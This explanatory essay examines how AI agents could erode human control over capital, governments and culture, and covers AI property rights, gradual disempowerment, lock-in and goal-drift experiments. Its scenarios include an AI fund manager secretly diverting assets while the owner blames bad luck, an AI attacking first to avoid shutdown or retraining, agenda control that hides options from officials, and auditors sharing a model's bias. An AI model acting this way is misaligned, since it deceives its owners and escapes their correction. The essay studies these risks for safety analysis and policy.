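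He also doubts that human property rights would be respected, since groups with wealth but little power have often lost what they had. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by a law professor and a philosopher (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), describes how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. The seizures also damaged Portugal's economy, because foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get it back and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants. AI agents that relied on contracts and property might therefore have reason to protect everyone's rights. Mowshowitz replies that AI agents could coordinate to take human property while still respecting one another's.

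People could also lose their share without any theft. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points to an argument from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by a blogger called Beren. Rapid technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and investors can't buy a small piece of everything because they don't know what is worth buying. AI agents would know more, and if that earned them even slightly higher returns, the advantage would compound.

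People could own a much smaller share of the economy and still be rich. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept only 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as the whole world has today. Mowshowitz says he would happily live in such a world, even if others owned galaxies, as long as his own wealth was secure. He worries that great wealth tends to become power, which could make everyone else's wealth insecure. But even if people were safe, the way the other 99% was used would affect the long-run future.

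### Directing capital without owning it

An agent can influence how capital is used without owning any. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an investment fund that takes people's money and returns more of it a few years later, with no humans involved in between. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems make most trades and run most investment firms, factories and data centres. The people who still make decisions rely on other AI systems to understand what is going on.

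The owner of such a fund has a right to its profits and can dismiss its manager. Until she uses these powers, the manager decides how to invest the money and could divert some of it. Suppose a fund earns 10% a year and its manager moves 1% of the assets each year into projects that serve its own aims. If those projects also grow 10% a year, they will make up 26% of the combined wealth after 30 years and half of it after 69. The owner would see returns of about 9% and could easily blame the shortfall on bad luck or high costs.

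An AI manager could also influence the future without reducing the owner's profit. If two factories are expected to earn the same profit, it can choose the one that better suits its aims, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with either choice. But a manager that always picked the more profitable project could do this only when the options were about equally profitable, so its influence would be much smaller than an owner's. It could have more freedom in decisions whose results take decades to appear, such as which technologies to research.

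Several things limit how far AI managers can steer capital toward their own goals. Clients may leave a fund that earns 9% for one that earns 10%. Diverting money leaves records that accountants or other AI systems can check. An owner can withdraw her profits and spend them as she likes. These safeguards work best when owners can compare independent managers. If most funds use copies of the same few models, their managers might all favour the same projects, and the AI auditors might share the bias. Clients comparing returns would then notice only managers that earned less than the rest, and would miss aims that all the managers shared.

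Owners may also choose to give up control. Someone who wants her fortune to serve one purpose for centuries could put it in a trust, appoint an AI manager and forbid her heirs to interfere. The trust would legally own the property. If the manager interpreted the purpose differently from the founder, it would use the money according to its own interpretation, and after her death there might be nobody with the authority to correct it.

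### What the law allows in 2026

In the United States, AI systems are property. Salib and Goldstein explain that these systems can't make enforceable contracts, and that a system's owner may delete it or take anything it earns. A company isn't human either, but it can own property and sue in its own name. An AI agent can therefore do a great deal through a company, although the company or its human owners hold the legal rights.

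Some states have gone further by declaring that AI can't be a legal person. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and by late June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. None of these laws or bills has an expiry date or requires legislators to review it as the science develops.

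Ohio's bill addresses capital most directly. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, it would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and from owning, controlling or holding title to property. Missouri's bill has a similar ban on company roles, according to a summary by the Missouri House of Representatives. Such rules could stop an AI from holding a formal position, but a human director could still approve whatever an AI recommended. Ohio's ban on controlling property might reach further, depending on how courts applied it to software that already trades shares.

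### The case for letting AI agents own property

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes violent conflict more likely. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to attack first. They illustrate this with a game. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A simple promise of peace wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

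One proposal is to give AI agents rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An agent could then invent a vaccine in exchange for compute, and a court could enforce the bargain. Suppose each trade is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking, so both have a reason to keep the peace. Fines would also begin to deter agents, because they would have property to lose.

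The result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein write that if the two sides cared less about later gains, they would generally just need more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and attacking yields more. Peace yields more only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. At one trade a day, that limit is about 20% a year, and many agents might be that patient, but at one trade a year it would require extraordinary patience.

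The game also gives a successful attacker a fixed 5,000 points, although a real attacker could invest what it seized and make it grow. Trade then has to offer something that the attacker couldn't get by using those resources itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage provides this. An AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to free its chips for something else. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the scarce resource is one that people also need, such as energy. The AI might then prefer to take the power supply and let people starve.

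They also recognise that property could make agents more powerful. They would deny agents the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or have comprehensive privacy, and would grant them property rights only on the condition that they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. In their view, rights would mainly affect moderately powerful agents, which would otherwise be likely to attack. Weak agents would gain too little from rights to become dangerous, and extremely powerful ones could attack regardless of the law.

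Even if all this worked, it would reduce the risk of violence but not preserve human influence. One of their examples is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Each time it trades a vaccine formula for compute, people become healthier and more of the world's computers search for primes. Every trade could benefit both sides, and almost all compute could still end up serving a goal that no person shares.

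### Whether people could copy the winning strategy

People might keep their share of influence if they had equally good AI working for them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a similar strategy and gain about as much influence. For example, if an AI could get rich by buying land near power plants, people's own AI systems could advise them to do the same. The name comes from a type of game theory proof in which one player can always do at least as well as the other by borrowing her strategy.

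Christiano uses "influence" to mean flexible influence, such as money or compute, which its holder can later use for whatever she decides she wants, so people wouldn't have to settle their final goals before competing. If the assumption held, people who began with 90% of the world's resources could still have about 90% much later, even if machines made every investment. Christiano introduced the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he discusses several ways it could fail.

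People may care less than AI agents about the distant future. Suppose people hold 90% of all resources but set aside only a tenth of that for long-run purposes, while unaligned agents hold 10% and save all of it. People then control only 47% of long-run resources (9 parts to the agents' 10). Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, because people who care about the long run could copy the agents' strategy from then on. The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value, especially if people would have saved more after careful thought.

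The assumption also requires aligned AI to be as capable as unaligned AI. If making a system trustworthy lowered its returns even slightly, people's share of capital would gradually shrink. People also can't copy every strategy safely. They need food, clean air and protection from weapons, while software can survive as a backup, so a strategy that made the Earth hard to live on would harm people far more than machines.

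Dai's deeper objection is that an AI system that defers to its owner may repeat her mistakes. If she can't understand a complicated strategy, she may refuse to approve it, while an unaligned agent is free to use it. Christiano answered that she wouldn't have to approve each step. She could ask the system to gain flexible influence on her behalf and to keep her in control. This would let her compete, but she would have to trust the system's judgement about whether she was still in control, which makes reliable alignment even more important.

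Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources away. Even if researchers knew how to align AI, many people might not bother to do it, or might hand their money to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He considered giving resources away worse than dropping out of the competition, because it adds to the resources of agents with other aims. Someone who leaves $1 million idle falls behind as others grow richer, but giving it to such an agent also helps that agent outgrow everyone else.

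## How human influence can shrink without a takeover

People can also lose influence when no AI agent is trying to gain it. A company replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, a government automates its tax office, and a lonely man starts talking to a chatbot every evening. Each decision may be sensible, but institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences, and each replacement weakens that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough replacements could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power.

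People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions depend on them. A government that wants a productive economy has to keep people healthy and teach them to read, and even a dictator has to keep his soldiers loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. They argue that even terrible institutions have always needed enough living, cooperative people to run them, and that AI could remove that need.

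### Three chains of replacement

Most of the American economy consists of people making things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay workers. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a company called Hammer Co., which employs people to shape the steel, run the factory and sell the hammers. Suppose a competitor buys robots that make hammers much faster, so Hammer Co. has to do the same or close. It then lets AI agents choose its suppliers and investments, because it loses orders while waiting for a manager's approval. Its former employees have less to spend, so it sells fewer hammers to households and more to automated firms that build data centres. Students stop training for jobs like these, which makes companies even more dependent on AI. Eventually, Hammer Co. has almost no human workers or customers, and its profits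 no longer depend on whether people are doing well.

People could lose economic influence even as they grow richer. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending doubled, people would live better, but their share of total spending would fall from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy. How far either goes depends largely on how much capital people still own.

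Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs need people to spread them, which limits how harmful to people they can become. A sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out. If AI systems can spread an idea by themselves, it could keep spreading even if it harmed people.

Human influence could begin to shrink through something as ordinary as an AI companion that is always patient. Users enjoy talking to it and start asking it for news and advice, and its developer keeps the versions that hold their attention longest. Users also post their favourite conversations online, where developers collect text to train the next models, so ideas that AI systems can easily repeat spread further. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations,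 journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. Suppose a government automates its army and police because rival countries are doing so. Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, and educating future workers begins to look like a cost instead of an investment. When citizens protest, automated police can't refuse an order to stop them. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to draft and explain laws. A general strike would once have been a serious threat. A month-long strike could cost a government most of that month's income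 if taxes on work supply 80% of its revenue, but very little if they supply 5%.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the source of state revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and taxpayers, so it is a poor guide to a state that needs almost no one in those roles.

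### How losses in one area speed losses in others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state and culture may fail to keep the economy in check, because companies can influence both. Voters could demand laws against harmful companies, and consumers could boycott them, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gain from replacing people would have the same reason to influence laws and opinion, and more money to do it with.

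Remedies for one loss of influence can also cause another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would recover their spending power, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. If the government restricted manipulative AI content to protect culture, it would gain power over what citizens could read.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much such links could matter. If human influence over each of the three areas falls by 2% a year, it would halve in about 35 years and fall to a tenth of its original level in about 115. If every 10% of influence lost in the other areas also adds one percentage point to the annual decline, influence would halve in about 16 years and fall to a tenth in about 33. After five years, people would still have about 90% of their influence in the first case and 88% in the second, so it would be very hard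 to tell early on which path society was following.

### Whose goals steer the result

None of these steps requires a power-seeking AI agent. Each system may do exactly what its owner asks, but competition limits what owners can ask for. A company that told its agents to put customers' welfare ahead of profit might lose business to one that didn't. Over time, the economy would increasingly serve whatever helped organisations survive, such as profit for companies, military strength for states and attention for media. People once pursued these goals as means to other ends. As with Christiano's automated PepsiCo, the goals could keep shaping the world after those ends had disappeared.

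The aims of AI agents would still matter wherever competition left room for choice, for example when an AI fund manager chose between equally profitable projects. Owners would have some choice too, especially in companies with few rivals. The result could therefore be a mixture of what competition rewards, what AI systems prefer and what a few owners want. Human goals could lose most of their influence on the long-run future even if no AI agent's goals replaced them.

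### The case that people would stay in control

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats handing decisions to AI mostly as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, objects that handing over decisions could be very good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker could give them more of what they want. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has more control over her health than one who treats herself.

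The patient benefits because the doctor works for her and she can find another one. An AI system that faithfully served a hospital's owners might treat her differently. Kulveit and colleagues accept that individual systems may be well aligned with their designers, but argue that this isn't enough to preserve human influence. The critic answers that everyone could have an AI that represented their own interests, including in politics. The patient's AI could read a 900-page bill overnight and explain which clauses would hurt her. This would help her a great deal while her vote still counted, but less if she had no way to change the law.

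The critic also doubts that people would lose their economic influence. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default. Those owners would decide which films and companions AI systems produced, and others would copy the habits of people who were visibly thriving. But only a small part of humanity owns much capital, so this is mainly an argument that some people would keep their influence.

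The same is true of the state. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, which is few enough for them to agree on limits. If researchers had solved alignment, AI advisers could also give these leaders honest warnings. The critic finds it hard to see how they would all lose power, and guesses, without using a model, that the disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those dangers had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance, which would still be a serious risk.

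The long-run future depends heavily on whether a few people keep control or nobody does, because those few would still pursue human goals, even if only their own. For someone without capital or political office, the two outcomes may differ little.

The guess doesn't cover a world in which alignment is only partly solved, where AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve people. The critic considers this the most distinctive version of the argument, but doubts that such a world would last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. They would probably either be trustworthy enough to fix the remaining problems or bad enough to sabotage the work, which is a more familiar kind of AI risk.

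But the essay also describes how partial alignment might persist. About 20 AI companies compete in several rival parts of the world, and the most profitable systems spend some resources on their own aims. People who use these systems come to believe that this is acceptable, or that events 20 years away don't matter. They choose AI assistants that play down the danger. Those who still worry start fewer AI companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected. It relies on people changing their beliefs to suit their interests, which is common.

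### Whether the problem can wait

Because a slow problem gives people time to respond, the critic suggests leaving much of the work until later, when people will understand the danger better and have more capable AI to help them. If everyone were losing influence, they would also all have a strong reason to stop the loss.

This works well for problems people can see, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control may be too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes one way this could happen, which he calls agenda control. Suppose an AI system reviews 20 possible policies and shows a minister the best three. She makes the final choice every time, so any official record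 would show that a human was in charge, even though she never learns about the other 17 policies.

Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. If the override rate fell from 20% to 1% over a few years, officials might have stopped paying attention, or the recommendations might have improved. An agency could check by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone rejected it.

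People also need a way to act on what they find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Waiting is reasonable as long as those means remain, but some of the best ones could disappear before most people felt much need to use them. Workers, for example, can threaten to strike only while employers need them.

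### How societies might push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises these scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without any serious opposition. He points out that all the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the problem worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change. People organise, form new parties and fight over who will benefit from a technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

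People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon replace everyone could cause a political crisis long before AI can do so. Jedlička calls such a crisis a social singularity. It might stop the loss of human influence, but it could also lead to very harmful conflict.

In the model above, a fairly small difference in how strongly people resist could decide whether human influence stabilises or keeps shrinking. Suppose people push back harder as they lose more, so that every 10% of lost influence cuts 1.5 percentage points from the annual decline. Influence would then stop falling at 60% of its original level. If their efforts cut only 1.1 points, it would keep falling towards zero.

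Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They expect companies and countries that hold back on AI to lose out to those that don't, and they expect AI-equipped states to become better at preventing unrest. Jedlička is right that they don't examine how opposition would form or when it might succeed. The American state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood suggest that some resistance will come early, while voters and workers still have plenty of leverage. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

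### Evidence from conversations with AI

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs that AI assistants weaken people's control over their own lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that protects users' privacy by summarising patterns across conversations. When they wrote the study, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

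The study counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could distort a person's view of reality, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their values. Asking Claude to fix a spreadsheet wouldn't count, but a conversation might if a woman asked whether to leave her husband and then sent him the message Claude wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 400,000 severe cases a week.

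Some users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and Claude wrote them and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few later regretted sending messages it had drafted, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, but this could reflect a change in who gave ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That may be the most important finding for the long run, because developers train models on people's ratings. A model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, sometimes chose the more disempowering reply. Competition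 for satisfied users could therefore reward the kind of AI companion described in the cultural chain above.

The study measured potential harm in single conversations, so it couldn't show whether most of these users acted on what Claude told them. Someone who relies on Claude to write her love letters can also still vote and strike. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people who work with AI outcompete those who work alone, but their work reflects their own values less well, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces the workers. The study gives some evidence that people hand over such judgements, but none yet that this changes what institutions do.

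### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. One risk was loss of human agency, defined as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

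The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming that companies and governments took reasonable, affordable precautions. They gave every risk at least a 5% chance, but only five more than 10%. Concentration of power was among those five, at 11%, while loss of human agency was between 5% and 10%. Like the critic, the experts rated concentrated power as the more likely of the two, but by much less than a factor of ten. The comparisons differ, though, because the survey's loss-of-agency category included individuals feeling disempowered or becoming less able to think for themselves, whereas the critic was estimating the chance that all of humanity would lose control.

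In the survey, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally serious harm to something like democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss is less than 0.1% of one year's world output, so an event could easily qualify without reducing humanity's long-run influence. The survey's five-year horizon is also short for a loss of influence that might take decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried and that forecasters with good track records tend to give lower probabilities. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that the categories overlap, so the 24 probabilities shouldn't be added together.

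The experts' written comments are more informative about the long-run claim than the percentages are. One expert gave loss of agency a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even with precautions, arguing that cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another worried that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and could no longer switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. That expert expected the problem to receive little attention in the next five years, even though those years might offer the best chance to prevent it. These comments are reasons to take the argument seriously, but they add little independent evidence because the experts are reasoning about the future much as Kulveit and colleagues do.

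### What governments have done by late 2026

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on the most capable AI systems, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could test models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers pay when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

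These proposals deal mainly with what a particular model might do, so Hammer Co. could still replace its whole workforce with models that had passed every test. Some of the measures might help indirectly. Liability would make it more expensive to rely on careless agents, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Slower progress would give people more time to respond while employers and governments still needed them. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

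Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks called for AI to stay "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

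Such an agreement would address one way people could lose influence, since soldiers can refuse orders and machines generally won't. Its effect would depend heavily on how many people were involved. If one officer approved the actions of 10,000 drones, a human would still be involved, but a government that wanted to fire on its own citizens would have to persuade only her instead of 10,000 soldiers. The agreement also wouldn't apply to the tax office, the courts or the companies where most of the replacement of people would happen.

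State bills like Ohio's, which would bar AI systems from owning property or running companies, address the problem more directly. Governments could also start by measuring how much influence people are handing over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Collecting these figures wouldn't require slowing AI down, but Transformer's account of the three proposals includes no requirement to collect them.

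## Whether the goals that win out would stay fixed

So far, power has always changed hands eventually. Lock-in would end that pattern by keeping some goals or institutions in control for a very long time, with nobody realistically able to change them. Whether AI could cause lock-in depends on why past rulers and institutions eventually lost power.

### Why past rulers and values lost control

Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. After she died in 1558, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Mary couldn't make her successor share her aims, and even a ruler with a loyal heir depends on soldiers and officials who want things for themselves. Persecution sometimes works. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished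 from Europe by 1350. But destroying the sect didn't protect the Church from the Reformation less than two centuries later.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could weaken each of the usual causes of change. The table shows how, and what might still go wrong.

| What ended past control | What AI could change | What might still go wrong |
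|---|---|---|
| Death | Software doesn't age, and new copies can replace damaged ones | One event could destroy every copy |
| Succession | A ruler could hand power to an AI system with her aims | The system's aims might differ from hers |
| Imperfect transmission | Designers could choose what each new generation of machines wants | New knowledge could change how machines understand a goal |
| Rebellion | Loyal machines could replace soldiers and police | One shared flaw could make them all disloyal at once |
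| Rivals | A large lead in AI could leave no serious competitor | Rivals could have good AI too |

Rivals are the hardest of these to remove, because AI that strengthens one country can strengthen its neighbours as well.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

The most detailed case for lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a complicated set of goals, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument doesn't imply that anyone would do this.

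An AI system's goals are somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can copy those numbers exactly. If one copy develops an error, comparing it with the others will reveal it. Suppose an institution keeps several copies and replaces any failed ones every January, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. With ten copies that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰, which is negligible even over a million years. But if a war had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying all ten, they would last only about 10,000 years on average. Adding more copies in the same places wouldn't help, so the institution would have to spread its copies widely, eventually beyond Earth.

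Stored goals also need an interpreter. Judges gradually change what a written constitution means, partly because its authors are no longer there to ask. An AI system that understood what the founders intended could apply their constitution to cases they never imagined. If that system changed as it learned, the institution could load the original version to check whether the current one was still faithful. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

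Other AI systems would then run the police, the army and the courts. Their designers would build them to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal machines. A general who wanted to stage a coup would have no human soldiers to persuade. After a natural disaster, any surviving machines could reload the stored copies and rebuild.

All this is easiest for a single dominant power. Without one, a country could still lock in its own institutions if it could keep its share of global power. Two countries could also sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforced. Each would have to verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than researchers have today.

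The claim about how long goals would stay fixed therefore depends on reliable alignment, a secure starting position and the absence of any outside force strong enough to interfere. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must also keep its risk of losing control below about 1 in 1.4 million a year, and no trial lasting a few decades could confirm a risk that small.

If people never learn to give AI systems the goals they choose, they can't use those systems to lock in human goals. But misaligned AI agents might later work out how to pass their own goals on to their successors, and could then lock those in.

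### Which early events could have lasting effects

Goals can shape the distant future even if the world keeps changing. MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for cases where an event could easily have gone differently, has effects that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot.

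He thinks several such events are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, including the creation of AI-enforced institutions and the concentration of global power in a few hands. The first immortal people could matter too. If Stalin had been able to train a very close AI imitation of himself, copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. People may also gain precise control over minds. A government that designed its citizens to approve of it wouldn't need to watch them, and a zealot could alter his own brain so that no evidence would make him doubt.

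Space settlement is the event most closely tied to capital. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would get most of them. AI agents that held a share of wealth only briefly, at the time of the auction, could then own part of the universe permanently.

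A government might also reach lock-in gradually. It could use 10 secure years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of failure shrinks along the way. With a 10% chance of failure at every step, the government would have only a 12% chance of completing 20 steps, which would cover about 10 million years. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each step, it would have an 81% chance of never failing.

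MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, is also unsure about lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named it as one of the weakest points of his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

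### Whether competition would choose the goals

If no single power takes control, competition could keep changing which goals win. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to any systems that vary and compete, including AI agents. Companies will copy the agents that perform best and drop the others. Agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may spread furthest, even if nobody intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI system that helped build successors that were more intelligent but harder to understand would be selfish in this sense, whatever its motive.

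Robin Hanson made a related argument about space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). If many groups race outwards, the groups at the frontier will be those that put the most resources into expanding, whatever they originally wanted. This would be bad for most human goals, since music and leisure use resources that a rival could put into growth. If a settlement grew 1 percentage point a year more slowly than its rival because it used resources on them, it would be about 22,000 times smaller after 1,000 years.

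However, patient agents could keep up by delaying their goals. An agent that loved paintings and one that loved paper clips could both expand as fast as possible for 1,000 years and start making paintings or paper clips only when the race to expand was over. Competition would eliminate impatient agents without favouring either goal. Human goals could survive too, if people or their AI agents were willing to wait that long. But if the race never ended, the patient agents would never start making paintings or paper clips.

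Selection also requires variation among goals. If agents copy their goals exactly, no new variants appear, and a dominant power could forbid others to compete. Selection could therefore strongly affect which goals win before lock-in but have little effect afterwards.

### Whether an intelligent agent would keep its final goal

Many writers on AI risk think a rational agent would never change its final goal, whether that goal is making paper clips or serving humanity. They argue that it would judge every action by its current goal, and adopting a new goal would make it less likely to achieve the current one. Defenders of this view, including Bostrom, accept that people sometimes change what they live for. They attribute this to the human mind being a mix of instincts and social influences, with no truly final goal.

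Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, objects that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. Suppose an AI has turned everything into paper clips, including all the paper and all the people. It then has to decide whether a bent wire that nobody can ever use still counts as a paper clip. If it decides the wire doesn't count, it has been failing at its goal. Totschnig also argues that a better understanding of the world could lead an agent to conclude that its goal isn't worth pursuing.

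The point about meaning is persuasive for vague goals, and most human goals are vague. The point about worth is harder to establish, because an agent needs some other standard to judge its final goal by, and an agent with only one goal has none. But trained agents may well have a mixture of aims, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect. They would then be more like the muddled human in the defenders' reply than the ideal agent, and one aim could give them a reason to revise another.

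This is also a problem for the plan to consult an original copy. Suppose the current AI asks a copy from 500 years ago whether a newly invented kind of mind counts as a person. The copy may not understand the question without studying the past 500 years, but studying them may change its idea of a person too.

If agents revised their goals, lock-in would be less certain, but people could lose from this as easily as gain. An AI built to make paper clips might come to value something better, while one that had served people loyally might decide that doing so was a mistake. In an earlier summary of the paper, Totschnig asks how confident people can be that the principles an agent chooses for itself would include respect for humans.

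### How stable current agents are

Several experiments have tested whether agents keep to a goal during one long task, though none can follow an agent for centuries. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) had four models from 2024 run a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent was instructed to maximise profit but kept receiving emails and news articles urging it to cut carbon emissions instead. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget spent on suitable investments fell, compared with a run without this pressure. After 30 rounds, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions stressed that profit was the agent's only goal.

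Another version tested whether an instrumental goal would take over. The agent had to pursue profit for a while to finance later cuts in emissions, then switch to making those cuts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly after 64. Agents were more likely to hold on to shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. Much of the drift seemed to come from agents repeating the pattern of their earlier actions.

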